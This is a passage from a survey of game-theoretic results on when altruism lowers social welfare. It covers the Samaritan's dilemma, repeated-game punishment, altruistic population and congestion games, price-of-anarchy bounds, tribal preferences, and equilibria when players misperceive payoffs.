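More altruism on the child's side also solves the problem. Spending gains him 1 and costs his parent 2, so he saves if his own weight is above 1/2. Any weight high enough to make the parent help also makes the child save, so with these payoffs W never falls if the two have the same weight. W can fall if the help is worth 3.5, because the parent then helps when α is above 4/7 and the child spends when α is below 3/4. At a shared weight of 0.65, he spends, she helps, and W is 7.5 instead of 8. If a coin toss decided who played which role, each person would expect 3.75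 instead of 4, so both would be worse off for caring about each other. Alger and Weibull describe a similar result by Lindbeck and Weibull from 1988, in which people save too little for old age because they expect others to help them. Everyone would gain from a binding agreement not to help.

Under the rotten kid theorem, even a selfish child acts in the family's interest if an altruistic parent moves last, which seems to contradict the Samaritan's dilemma. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2006) analyzes when each holds, in a game between one altruist and several selfish agents. An altruist who moves last can reach her best outcome only if the selfish agents can't change how much she must give up for each unit she adds to their payoffs. In the example above, the child can change this, because his parent can help him only if he spends. If his parent could also give up 2 to add 3 to his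 payoff when he saves, a selfish child would get 6 by saving and 4 by spending, so he would save, and W would be 9.

In general, an altruist who moves first can reach her best outcome only if no selfish agent's action affects anyone else's payoff at the margin. A parent who can rule out help in advance meets this condition, because she then gets 5 whether the child saves or spends.

Preventing exploitation can itself be wasteful. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruism often invites exploitation and leads family members to act in ways that hurt them all. They add that an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. Suppose the parent can lock her money away before the child decides, at a cost of 1.1. The child then saves, and her utility is 3.9 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.3, slightly more than the 6.2 she gets when he exploits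 her. But W is 6.9, slightly less than if she had let him exploit her.

A fixed weight doesn't capture everything people dislike about being exploited. The parent in this example cares only about the resulting payoffs, and would give the same help to a child who couldn't have saved as to one who chose not to. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds a separate dislike of helping people who don't reciprocate, because altruism alone cannot account for the different versions of Buchanan's dilemma.

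### Altruists who won't punish

Altruists also have trouble with threats in repeated games. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each counts a payoff in the next round d times as much as the same payoff now. Both play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. This sustains cooperation only if a player would lose more from the punishment than they would gain by defecting, and if the players are willing to carry out the punishment.

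Alger and Weibull derive both conditions for players with the same weight. The threat is strong enough if

d ≥ [T − R − α(R − S)]/[T − P − α(P − S)],

and the players will carry it out if α ≤ (P − S)/(T − P), the same threshold at which an altruist starts to cooperate with a defector. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, egoists need d to be at least 1/2. A little altruism helps, because it makes defecting less tempting, and at a weight of 1/4 the players need only d = 1/3. Above 1/4, each player would rather cooperate with a defector than punish him, so grim trigger fails however patient they are. It becomes unnecessary only at 2/3, where cooperating is best even in a single round. In between, patient egoists can get W = 6 in every round, while altruists who rely on this threat cannot. A pure equilibrium of the single round gives them only 5.

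Alger and Weibull analyze only grim trigger, which altruism undermines in this game, but altruism also makes available a better punishment that restores cooperation. At a weight of 1/2, the single round is a game of Chicken, so the players can agree that anyone who defects must then cooperate forever while the victim defects, and neither will want to deviate. The betrayer gains 0.5 in utility once and then gets 2.5 a round instead of 4.5, so cooperation is stable if d is at least 0.2. Egoists need a d of at least 1/2 whatever punishment they use, because a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting.

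In another case, which Alger and Weibull take from Bernheim and Stark, altruists are still willing to carry out the threat, but the threat becomes too mild. Two players claim shares x and y of some goods, up to a limit of 0.99. The player who claims x gets [x(1 − y)]^(1/4), and the other gets [y(1 − x)]^(1/4). If both claim half, each gets about 0.71. In a single round, egoists both claim 0.99 and get about 0.32 each, while altruists with a weight of 1/9 both claim 0.9 and get about 0.55 each.

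If someone claims more than half, the players play the single-round equilibrium forever as punishment. For the altruists, this lowers each player's private payoff by 0.16 a round, compared with 0.39 for egoists. Altruism also reduces the temptation to cheat, but by less. As a result, the lowest d that sustains equal sharing rises from about 0.25 for egoists to 0.33 at a weight of 1/9 and 0.39 at a weight of 1/2. (Alger and Weibull report a 40 per cent increase at a weight of 1/9, but their formula gives about a third.) Full altruists need no threat, because equal sharing already gives them the highest W.

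Altruism can also make it harder to design rules for a group. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) considers a designer choosing a game's rules so that its equilibria achieve some social goal. The players reason altruistically and reach a Berge equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is as high as the others' choices can make it. Any goal the designer can achieve with these players can also be achieved with self-interested ones, but some goals can be achieved only with self-interested players. This result is about what a designer can guarantee, so it doesn't imply that altruists do worse under any given set of rules.

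### Groups in which only some people are altruists

So far, most of the losses have come from players with intermediate weights. A mixture of full altruists and egoists can also do worse than egoists alone. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a large population in which everyone either cooperates or defects, and each person's payoff depends on the fraction u who cooperate. If W now stands for the average payoff,

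W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Egoists choose whichever action gives them the higher payoff. One person has a negligible effect on u, so altruists cooperate if slightly more cooperation would raise W and defect if it would lower W.

Hill and colleagues compare the worst equilibrium of the mixed population with the best equilibrium of an entirely selfish one. They prove that the mixed population can do worse only if W is convex, meaning that its slope increases as more people cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the altruists must also be numerous enough to bring u to the point where W is lowest,

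u* = (2P − S − T)/[2(R + P − S − T)].

u* can be above zero only if 2P exceeds S + T. This is almost the same condition under which altruists can get stuck at mutual defection in games like Almeida's. In both cases, the first few people to cooperate lower W.

In their example, R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Egoists all defect and get 20 each. The average payoff falls to its minimum of about 16, 20 per cent less than egoists get, when 17/36 of the population (about 47 per cent) cooperate. If there are at least that many altruists, this is an equilibrium, because at the minimum a slight change in cooperation has almost no effect on the average payoff, so altruists have no reason to prefer either action. The equilibrium is fragile, since every altruist would want to cooperate if slightly more people did, and to defect if slightly fewer did.

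The same formulas give a more robust example. Suppose half the population are altruists and all of them cooperate. The slope of W is then positive, so each altruist strictly prefers to keep cooperating, while each egoist strictly prefers to defect. Altruists get 11 and egoists get 21, for an average payoff of 16. The altruists could bring the average back to 20 by all defecting together, but the first to defect would lower it. The average payoff in this kind of equilibrium is lower than under universal selfishness whenever altruists make up between 17/36 and 17/18 of the population, or about 47 to 94 per cent.

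If the average payoff W is concave, so that its slope falls as more people cooperate, altruists can't do this kind of harm. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2, W rises from 2 to 3.125 as altruists join the population, until three quarters are cooperating. Altruists who join after that defect, because more cooperation would lower W.

This protection doesn't extend to games with more than two actions. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considers traffic in series-parallel road networks, where roads are joined end to end or side by side. Some drivers are full altruists and the rest are selfish. Delays grow at an increasing rate with traffic, which makes welfare concave, but altruists can still increase total congestion. The worst-case harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, vanishes as the share approaches 0 or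 1, and grows with the steepness of the delays. For any share in between, it exceeds the worst-case loss from all-selfish traffic relative to the optimum. These results concern the worst possible networks, so they don't show that altruistic drivers usually make traffic worse. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for conditions that guarantee altruists reduce congestion in such networks.

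### Raising everyone's weight together

Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, studies the effect of gradually raising a weight α that all players share. He mainly considers symmetric games, in which everyone has the same actions and payoffs, and follows one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. If this strategy changes continuously with α and never returns to the same point infinitely often, then W strictly increases when the strategy is stable at every weight along the way, and strictly decreases when it is what Milchtaich calls definitely unstable.

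The stability test has the players switch one after another from the equilibrium strategy to the same nearby alternative, and measures how each switch changes the switching player's utility. The strategy is stable if these changes are negative on average for every nearby alternative, and definitely unstable if they are positive on average for every one.

When two players each choose a number, such as an amount to contribute, Milchtaich has an exact formula. Let y be the equilibrium choice, V each player's private payoff there, and U a player's utility. Then

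dV/dα = −(1 − α)(U₁₁ + U₁₂)(dy/dα)².

U₁₁ measures how a player's incentive to choose a higher number changes as she raises her own choice, and U₁₂ measures how it changes as the other player raises his. If their sum is negative, a small joint increase gives both players a reason to come back down, so the equilibrium is stable, and V rises with α. If the sum is positive, a small joint increase gives both players a reason to go higher still, so the equilibrium is unstable, and V falls as α rises. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two competing firms have one stable and one unstable symmetric equilibrium. As the firms care more about each other, their profits rise at the stable equilibrium and fall at the unstable one.

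A fall in W at an unstable equilibrium can be a good sign. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −2, raising the weight from 1/2 to 0.8 lowers W at the mixed equilibrium from 0.89 to 0.10, because each player cooperates less often there. But this lower rate of cooperation also means that the players need less confidence in each other to reach mutual cooperation, where W is 2.

The opposite happens in Chicken, where cooperating becomes less attractive as the other player cooperates more. Milchtaich proves that in symmetric games of this type with two players and two actions, a higher shared weight never lowers W at the symmetric equilibrium. In the version with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, W at the mixed equilibrium rises from 5.1 at a weight of 1/2 to 5.7 at 0.6. This equilibrium is stable by Milchtaich's definition, which considers only changes to a strategy that everyone shares. That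 definition suits a large population better than a pair of particular people, between whom small departures from the equilibrium grow.

An equilibrium can also attract a population without meeting his definition. In one variant of rock–paper–scissors, where strategies that do better than average spread, a population that starts with all three strategies always converges to the same mixture. That mixture is neither stable nor definitely unstable by his test, and the average payoff falls from 0.069 among egoists to 0.038 at a weight of 0.4. So observing that a group reliably settles on an equilibrium isn't enough to tell whether more altruism would help, because that also depends on how people adjust their behaviour.

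The earlier losses are consistent with Milchtaich's theorem because they fall outside its conditions. The theorem describes how welfare changes at an existing equilibrium as altruism rises, and it doesn't rule out the appearance of worse equilibria. In Almeida's game, W doesn't fall at the cooperative equilibrium as α rises. The players lose only if they end up at mutual defection, which becomes an equilibrium at a weight of 2/3 and is stable above that weight.

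In the games about helping, the players have different roles, and W drops because a player switches abruptly from one action to another. Milchtaich extends his result to some games with unequal roles, but only where the players' choices vary continuously. If the players are patient enough, grim trigger gives W = 6 in every round for any weight up to 1/4. Above 1/4 it is no longer an equilibrium, so it can't be followed to higher weights.

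Players in mixed populations differ in how altruistic they are. If everyone in Hill and colleagues' example were a full altruist, the equilibrium at the lowest point of W would be definitely unstable. But when half are egoists, the equilibrium with an average payoff of 16 survives small disturbances, as long as no more than 1/36 of the population, all of them altruists, stop cooperating. If the egoists at this equilibrium also became full altruists, they would start to cooperate because more cooperation raises W, and the average payoff would rise to 21.

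## Worst-case losses in traffic, cost-sharing and other games with altruists

Single examples show that altruism can lower total welfare, but not how large the loss can get. To find out, computer scientists calculate the highest price of anarchy across a whole class of games, such as all road networks with a certain kind of delay. Most of these games concern costs, so the price of anarchy here is a ratio of total costs. As players become more altruistic, this maximum falls in some classes and rises in others.

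### Pigou's two roads

Suppose many drivers travel between two towns and can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. In this example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, selfish drivers all take the narrow road because it is never slower than the wide one, so everybody travels for an hour.

An altruistic driver also counts the delay she causes others. If there are 100 drivers and 60 are already on the narrow road, joining them adds a hundredth of an hour to each of their trips, or 0.6 hours in total, which is about as long as her own trip. In general, a driver who makes up a tiny share of the traffic spends d(x) on a road with traffic x and adds x·d′(x) to the others' total travel time, where d′(x) is the rate at which the travel time rises with traffic. With an altruism weight of α, she chooses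 as if the road took d(x) + αx·d′(x). This is (1 + α)x for the narrow road and still one hour for the wide road. She is indifferent between the two when x = 1/(1 + α), and the average travel time is then x² + (1 − x).

| Altruism weight α | Share on the narrow road | Average hours | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

Half-altruistic drivers thus achieve eight ninths of the possible saving. They do slightly worse, compared with the best possible outcome, if the wide road takes 1.5 hours. They then all stay on the narrow road and travel for an hour, although the average would fall to its minimum of 0.94 hours if a quarter of them took the wide road. Their average travel time is therefore 16/15, or about 1.07, times the minimum. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*,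 prove that this is the worst possible ratio for a weight of 1/2 in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. For a weight of α, the worst ratio is 4/(3 + 2α − α²).

Altruism helps even more on roads where delays rise steeply. If travel times can be polynomials of degree up to ten, their formula gives a worst case of about 3.5 for egoists and 1.15 for altruists with a weight of 1/2. Over all degrees, the worst case has no upper limit for egoists, but for altruists with weight α the limit is 1/α.

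The proof of the 1/α limit compares two sums, each taken as traffic on every road builds up from zero to its actual level. Adding up d(x) + x·d′(x) gives the total travel time, C. Adding up the altruists' version, d(x) + αx·d′(x), gives a smaller quantity, Φ, which is still at least αC. If the total time on each road rises at an increasing rate with traffic, the altruists' equilibrium is the traffic pattern with the lowest Φ. Φ at the equilibrium is therefore at most Φ at the optimum, which is at most C at the optimum. Since C is never more than Φ/α, total travel time at the equilibrium is at most 1/α times the total at the optimum.

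### Why a few large players can do worse

Pigou's example is a congestion game, in which facilities such as roads, network links or machines get slower as more players use them. A player may use several facilities at once, and her cost is the sum of their delays. In a linear congestion game, each facility's delay is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the number of players using it.

When each player is large enough to affect delays noticeably, full altruists can get stuck in a very bad equilibrium. Chen and colleagues give an example with, in effect, three drivers, three main roads and three side roads. Travel time is two minutes per user on a main road and one minute per user on a side road.

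| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1** | Main 1, side 1 | Main 2, main 3, side 2 |
| **Driver 2** | Main 2, side 2 | Main 1, main 3, side 3 |
| **Driver 3** | Main 3, side 3 | Main 1, main 2, side 1 |

If everyone drives direct, nobody shares a road and each trip takes 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If everyone takes the detour, each main road has two users and each trip takes 9 minutes, for a total of 27. A driver who then switches alone to her direct route still shares it with the two others, who use it for their detours, so her trip takes 8 minutes. She saves one minute but adds one minute to the others' combined time, so a full altruist has no reason to switch. An egoist would switch, and the only pure equilibrium for three egoists is the best outcome, in which everyone drives direct. In this network, full altruism raises the price of anarchy for pure equilibria from 1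 to 3.

Tiny drivers would leave the detours. If three streams of small cars replaced the three drivers, moving a little traffic to a direct route would remove 18 minutes of total travel time for every 10 it added. A large driver has to move all her traffic at once, which crowds the direct route. More generally, if total travel time on every road rises at an increasing rate as traffic grows, small shifts can improve any traffic pattern short of the optimum, and tiny altruists will make them. With large players, an outcome may be far from the best even though no single move would improve it.

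### How the smoothness method works

Researchers can't check every network, so they need an argument that covers all of them. The usual one is smoothness, which the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden set out in 2009. Let E be an equilibrium and O the social optimum, with total costs C(E) and C(O). Let D_i be what player i would pay if she alone switched from her action in E to her action in O. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so each player's cost is at most D_i, and adding over all players gives

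C(E) ≤ ΣD_i.

Next, find two numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for any two outcomes E and O in any game of the class,

ΣD_i ≤ λC(O) + μC(E).

Combining the two inequalities gives C(E) ≤ λC(O) + μC(E), and so C(E)/C(O) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

In linear congestion games, it is enough to consider facilities whose delay equals their number of users. If a facility has x users in E and y in O, its users' total cost is x² in E and y² in O. Each of the y players who use it in O would face a delay of at most x + 1, so the facility adds at most y(x + 1) to ΣD_i. For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)x², so λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3, and the price of anarchy is at most 5/2.

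An altruist may refuse to switch even when D_i is less than she pays now, because she also counts the effect on others. If her switch would raise the others' total cost by H_i, she stays as long as her present cost is at most D_i + αH_i. Chen and colleagues therefore replace ΣD_i with Σ(D_i + αH_i) and keep the rest of the argument. A player who joins a facility with x users delays each of them by one, and a player who leaves it relieves x − 1 others. The facility now contributes at most

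y(x + 1) + αxy − αx(x − 1),

which is no more than [(5 + 4α)/3]y² + [(1 − α)/3]x². The resulting limit is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for egoists to 3 for full altruists. Caragiannis and co-authors had found this limit for pure equilibria in 2010. The example with three drivers reaches it at every weight if the main roads take 1 + α minutes per user.

When drivers are tiny, the extra 1 in x + 1 disappears because no single driver adds noticeably to the traffic. The facility then contributes (1 + α)xy − αx², which is at most y² + [(1 − α)²/4]x². Setting λ = 1 and μ = (1 − α)²/4 gives the limit for linear roads, 4/(3 + 2α − α²).

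The method also covers more than Nash equilibria. It compares each player's result only with the result she would get by always taking one fixed action, so the limits also apply to long runs of play in which no player could have done noticeably better that way, judged by her own utility. Players who learn from experience can reach this condition without ever settling on an equilibrium.

### Results for different kinds of games

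Chen and colleagues apply the method, or a variant of it, to several other classes of games. Each limit in the table is exact, meaning that some games in the class reach it or come arbitrarily close to it.

| Class of game | Highest price of anarchy at weight α | Egoists | Full altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delays, many tiny players | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 4/3 | 1 |
| Linear delays, large players | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 5/2 | 3 |
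| Linear delays, large players who each pick one facility from the same list (pure equilibria) | 4/(3 + α) | 4/3 | 1 |
| Cost sharing among n players | n/(1 − α) | n | no limit |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Altruism does the most damage in cost-sharing games, where the users of a facility split its fixed cost equally. Suppose ten players who put a weight of 0.9 on each other's costs all use a facility that costs 100, although another would serve them all for 1. Each pays 10. A player who switches alone pays 1 and saves 9, but the other nine must now cover her share of 10, which counts for 9 in her utility. So she has no reason to switch, and the group pays 100 times as much as necessary. Egoists would all leave. The most expensive facility they might all stay with costs 10, because each then pays 1 and would pay the same by leaving alone. For full altruists, there is no limit on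 how expensive the old facility can be, because the first to leave always adds 1 to the total cost.

Altruism helps when large players each choose a single facility from the same list. Suppose two players choose between machine A, where the delay equals the number of users, and machine B, which has a fixed delay of 2. Two egoists may both use A, for a total of 4, because neither would gain by moving to B, although the total would fall to 3 if one did. Any positive weight on the other player's delay makes one of them move. In the worst case for weight α, B has a delay of 2 + α, and both players may stay on A, for a total of 4 instead of 3 + α. Full altruists always reach the optimum in these games, because if one machine has too many users, another has too few, and moving one player between them lowers the total cost. Drivers whose routes combine several roads can't always make such a simple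 switch.

This improvement applies only to pure equilibria. If m players each choose one of m identical machines at random, the expected total cost is 2m − 1, compared with m when they spread out. The ratio is 1.5 with two players and approaches 2 as m grows. Altruism can't help, because every machine looks the same to a player who doesn't know where the others will go.

In valid utility games, players choose resources, such as places to open a service, and social welfare W depends on all the resources chosen, with diminishing returns. W may exceed the sum of the private payoffs, but each player receives at least what she adds to W. Suppose player 1 serves either the north or the south of a town, player 2 serves the north or stays out, and W is the number of areas served. Player 1 always gets 1, and player 2 gets 1 only if she serves the north while player 1 serves the south. If player 1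 serves the north and player 2 stays out, W is 1, although 2 is possible. This is an equilibrium at every altruism weight, because neither player can change W or her own payoff by switching alone.

*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) offers a reason why altruism sometimes makes no difference. Suppose each player's cost equals exactly what her participation adds to the total cost. The others' combined cost is then the same whatever she does, so giving it more weight doesn't affect her choice. Traffic doesn't meet this condition. On a road where the delay equals the number of drivers, a driver who joins x others faces a delay of x + 1 but adds 2x + 1 to the total.

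These limits assume that all players have the same weight. If some are full altruists and others egoists, the best limit Chen and colleagues prove for linear congestion games is 7. Bilò's *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) lowers this to 4 for pure equilibria, but no known example has a ratio that high.

### Better best equilibria and worse worst ones

Bilò also calculates the highest price of stability, the ratio for the best equilibrium, in linear congestion games. His players put a weight of v on everyone else's cost and 1 − v on their own, so v = α/(1 + α). In terms of α, his formula for weights up to 1 becomes

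(1 + √3)/(√3 + α).

| Altruism weight α | Highest price of anarchy | Highest price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| 1/4 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| 1/2 | 2.80 | 1.22 |
| 3/4 | 2.91 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The price of stability for egoists is exactly 1 + 1/√3. As α rises from 0 to 1, the price of stability falls by 0.58 while the price of anarchy rises by 0.5.

Both changes have the same cause. An altruist rejects some moves that would benefit her but hurt others, which can keep a group at a good outcome or a bad one. At the optimum, a selfish move would raise the total cost, so the group benefits when she refuses it. In the network with three drivers, the same refusal keeps the drivers on their detours, even though driving direct hurts the others only while they are still on theirs.

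Chen and colleagues prove a looser limit on the price of stability, 2/(1 + α), by a method that also shows how players could reach a good equilibrium. Every move that an altruist wants to make lowers the game's potential. With linear delays, the potential always lies between (1 + α)/2 times the total cost and the total cost. If the players start at the optimum and make such moves until nobody wants to move again, the potential ends no higher than it started, so the total cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum. For cost-sharing games with n players, the same approach gives a limit of (1 − α)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) + α. With ten players, this limit falls from 2.9 for egoists to 1 for full altruists, while the price of anarchy starts at 10 and grows without limit as altruism increases. A group therefore has much more to gain from altruism if it can start from a good plan.

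Altruistic drivers also do better when they can move together. If two of the three leave their detours at the same time, the total falls from 27 minutes to 21. In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) study full altruists who can move in groups of up to k. The worst case improves as k grows in the types of congestion game they plot. They also report that when players move one at a time, no individual objective can bring the limit for linear congestion games below about 2.01. The limit is 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for full altruists, so neither selfishness nor full altruism is the best objective for players who can't coordinate.

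### Caring more about others than about oneself

When α is above 1, both ratios get worse. In linear congestion games, the highest price of anarchy becomes 2 + α (converted from the formula of Caragiannis and co-authors). The highest price of stability rises again, from 1 at α = 1 to 1.37 at α = 2. Both grow without bound as α increases, so even the best equilibrium can be very bad.

The two-machine example shows why. Suppose α = 5 and machine B has a delay of 7. One player uses A, with a delay of 1, and the other uses B. If the player on B moved to A, she would save 5 and delay the other player by 1, but she counts that delay five times, so she gains nothing by moving. The total delay stays at 8, although it would be 4 if both used A. In games where players pick one facility from the same list, the worst case for pure equilibria is (3 + α)/4 when α is at least 1. Players with a weight between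 0 and 7/3 still have a lower worst case than egoists.

### Friends and tribes

People usually care more about some people than others. *Inefficiency of Games with Social Context*, by Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, models this with a separate weight α_ij for how much each player i cares about each other player j. If players may care more about a friend than about themselves, the worst-case loss has no limit. If nobody does, the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is at most 7, or about 4.24 if each player picks a single facility and all facilities have the same delays. For the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising, the paper's upper bound is 2(n + 1) for n bidders, compared with a small constant for selfish bidders. An upper bound doesn't prove that friendship among bidders does that much harm.

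Bilò finds that the exact limit for pure equilibria in linear congestion games is 17/3, or about 5.67, and Rahn and Schäfer extend this result to the long runs of play that smoothness covers. The limit is higher than the 3 for full altruists because a player may care about everyone she would delay by moving and nobody she would relieve. In the smoothness calculation, a facility then contributes up to y(2x + 1), with nothing subtracted for the people she leaves behind.

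Friendship can also make the best equilibrium worse. When friends care equally about each other, Bilò's highest price of stability is between 1.71 and 2, compared with 1.58 for selfish players. When they care unequally about each other, a game may have no pure equilibrium. But friendship doesn't always make outcomes worse. When jobs compete for machines that run them at different speeds, and each machine runs its shortest job first, Rahn and Schäfer find a worst case of 4 for both friends and selfish players.

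In *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*, Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019) consider players split into tribes, who count the payoffs of their own tribe fully and ignore everyone else's. In the games they study, worst-case losses are larger than with either egoists or full altruists.

| Game | Egoists | Full altruists | Tribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining one of two social groups | 2 | 2 | 3 |
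| Joining one of k social groups | k | k | 2k − 1 |
| Investing effort in relationships, rewards add up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Investing effort in relationships, convex rewards | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Traffic with linear delays | 5/2 | 3 | 4 |

In one example, Ann and Amy belong to one tribe and Bob and Ben to the other. Two members of the same tribe each get 1 from being in the same social group. Ann and Bob each get 2 from being in the same group, as do Amy and Ben. If all four join one group, each gets 3 and W is 12. If each tribe keeps to its own group, each person gets 1 and W is 4. Ann would then gain 1 by joining the other group, so she would move if she were an egoist. She would also move if she were a full altruist, because Bob would gain 2 and Amy would lose only 1. But a tribal Ann counts only her own gain and Amy's loss, which cancel out, so she has no reason to move. The same is true of the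 other three.

The same thing happens on roads. Suppose a driver shares a road with a stranger, and each has a delay of 4. On another road, a member of her tribe and a second stranger each have a delay of 2, which would rise to 3 if she joined them. Moving would cut her delay by 1 and the first stranger's by 2, but add 1 each to the delays of her fellow tribe member and the second stranger. Total delay would fall by 1, but she ignores both strangers, and her gain would only equal her fellow tribe member's loss, so she has no reason to move.

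Coordination within the tribe doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a woman can invest her time in a stranger, which gives her and the stranger 2 each, or in a member of her tribe, which gives her and that member 1 each. Her tribe gets 2 either way, so its members have no reason to prefer the stranger even if they choose together, although W would be 4 with the stranger and only 2 with the tribe member. An egoist and a full altruist would both choose the stranger.

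### What the worst case can't tell us

A limit for a class of games doesn't show how altruism changes any particular game. In linear congestion games, the limit rises from 2.5 for egoists to 3 for altruists, but the worst network for egoists may not be the worst for altruists. Within this class, altruism can raise a game's price of anarchy from 1 to 3, as with the three drivers, or lower it from 4/3 to 1, as with the two machines when B has a delay of 2.

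Worst-case equilibria may also be rare. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, study congestion games in which each facility charges a toll that depends only on its own delays and number of users. They prove that in any such game that reaches the highest price of anarchy, every player is indifferent between her equilibrium action and her action at the optimum. The result also holds for players who share an altruism weight, because they choose like egoists who pay a toll equal to α times the delay they cause others. The three drivers are indifferent in this way in their worst equilibrium, so a small change in the delays could make them leave their detours.

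But an equilibrium can be almost as bad without being so fragile. If the main roads take 1.5 minutes per user instead of 2, the three detours take 21 minutes in total and the direct routes 7.5, a ratio of 2.8. If only one driver left her detour, the total would rise to 21.5, so full altruists strictly prefer to stay. Hill, Collins and Brown's result rules out a strict preference only at the worst ratio, but they also show that the upper limit on the price of anarchy falls as players more strongly prefer their equilibrium actions.

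Measuring the average loss instead of the worst case also has problems. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) examines two families of congestion games to which the 5/2 limit does not apply and in which the price of anarchy has no limit. When play starts from a random point, the average final cost is at most twice the optimum in one family and equal to the optimum in the other. However, shifting the costs without changing any incentives can make the ratio of average cost to the optimum arbitrarily large too.

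Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism makes equilibria better or worse, and they point out that such a study would have to control many variables. To predict altruism's effect in a real group, we would need to know which games its members play, how they reach an equilibrium and whether they can coordinate their moves.

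## What an equilibrium is when players misperceive the game

The altruists in the results so far know the payoffs and predict one another correctly. When players are wrong about the payoffs, "equilibrium" can mean two things. In the first, players misread their own payoffs but still predict correctly what the others will do. Commuters may be like this if they misjudge how much a delay hurts them but know from experience how busy each road is. In the second, players believe they are in different games, and each works out an equilibrium of the game she believes she is in and plays her part of it. Under both concepts, we judge the outcome by the objective payoffs.

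### A game of joint effort

Suppose two business partners each decide how much effort to put in. A player who chooses effort x while her partner chooses y earns

x(ky + 1 − x).

The number k, which we set to 1/2, measures how much one partner's effort adds to the return on the other's. Her payoff is highest when x = (1 + ky)/2, so she works harder if her partner does. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Actions are strategic substitutes if one player doing more makes the other want to do less.

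Two selfish players who know k each choose 2/3 and earn 4/9 (about 0.444). If both chose 1, they would each earn 1/2, which is the social optimum. They choose less because neither considers how her effort benefits the other. Bester and Güth studied a similar two-player model in 1998. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes it as a model where each player's action benefits the other.

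Now suppose a player puts a weight of α on her partner's payoff. Her utility is x(ky + 1 − x) + αy(kx + 1 − y), which we can rearrange as

x[k(1 + α)y + 1 − x] + αy(1 − y).

She can't affect the last term, because it contains only her partner's effort. The rest is the payoff of a selfish player in a game with k(1 + α) in place of k. So for any effort by her partner, an altruist with weight α chooses what a selfish player would choose if she believed that k(1 + α) was the true value of k. With k = 1/2, a weight of 1/3 has the same effect as believing that k is 2/3, and full altruism has the same effect as believing that it is 1.

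Two egoists who both believe that k is 1 therefore reach the social optimum by mistake. Larger errors make them overwork. If both believe that k is 1.25, they choose 4/3 and earn 4/9, the same as they would earn with correct beliefs. If both believe it is 1.5, they choose 2 and earn nothing.

### One mistake, two outcomes

Suppose one player believes that k is 2/3 for both players, while her partner knows that it is 1/2. Under the first concept, each chooses the best reply to the other's actual effort, given the payoffs they perceive. She chooses x = 1/2 + y/3 and he chooses y = 1/2 + x/4, which gives x = 8/11 and y = 15/22. Her objective payoff is about 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 she would earn if she knew the truth.

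Under the second concept, she solves the game with k = 2/3, in which both players choose 3/4. He solves the game with k = 1/2, in which both choose 2/3. So she chooses 3/4 and he chooses 2/3, and each wrongly expects the other to choose the same number. She earns 0.4375, which is less than 0.444.

| | Her effort | His effort | Her payoff | His payoff | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that k = 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
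| She believes k = 2/3, first concept | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.446 | 0.465 | 0.911 |
| She believes k = 2/3, second concept | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.4375 | 0.472 | 0.910 |
| Both believe k = 2/3, either concept | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.9375 |
| Social optimum | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In both cases she works harder than is good for her, given what he does. Under the first concept he foresees this and works harder too, and she gains slightly more from his extra effort than she loses by overworking. Under the second he doesn't foresee it, so she loses by overworking and gets nothing in return. He gains from her mistake either way, and W rises.

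She gains under the first concept only because the efforts are complements. If k were −1/2 and she believed it was −2/3, she would reduce her effort, he would increase his at her expense, and her payoff would fall from 0.160 to 0.157.

The first concept suits people who have watched each other for a long time, and the second suits one-off encounters. Even under the first, the mistaken player expects to earn 0.529 but gets 0.446, so the concept assumes she doesn't notice the difference or explains it away. Self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium address this problem directly by describing beliefs that survive experience.

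### The same behaviour with a different welfare account

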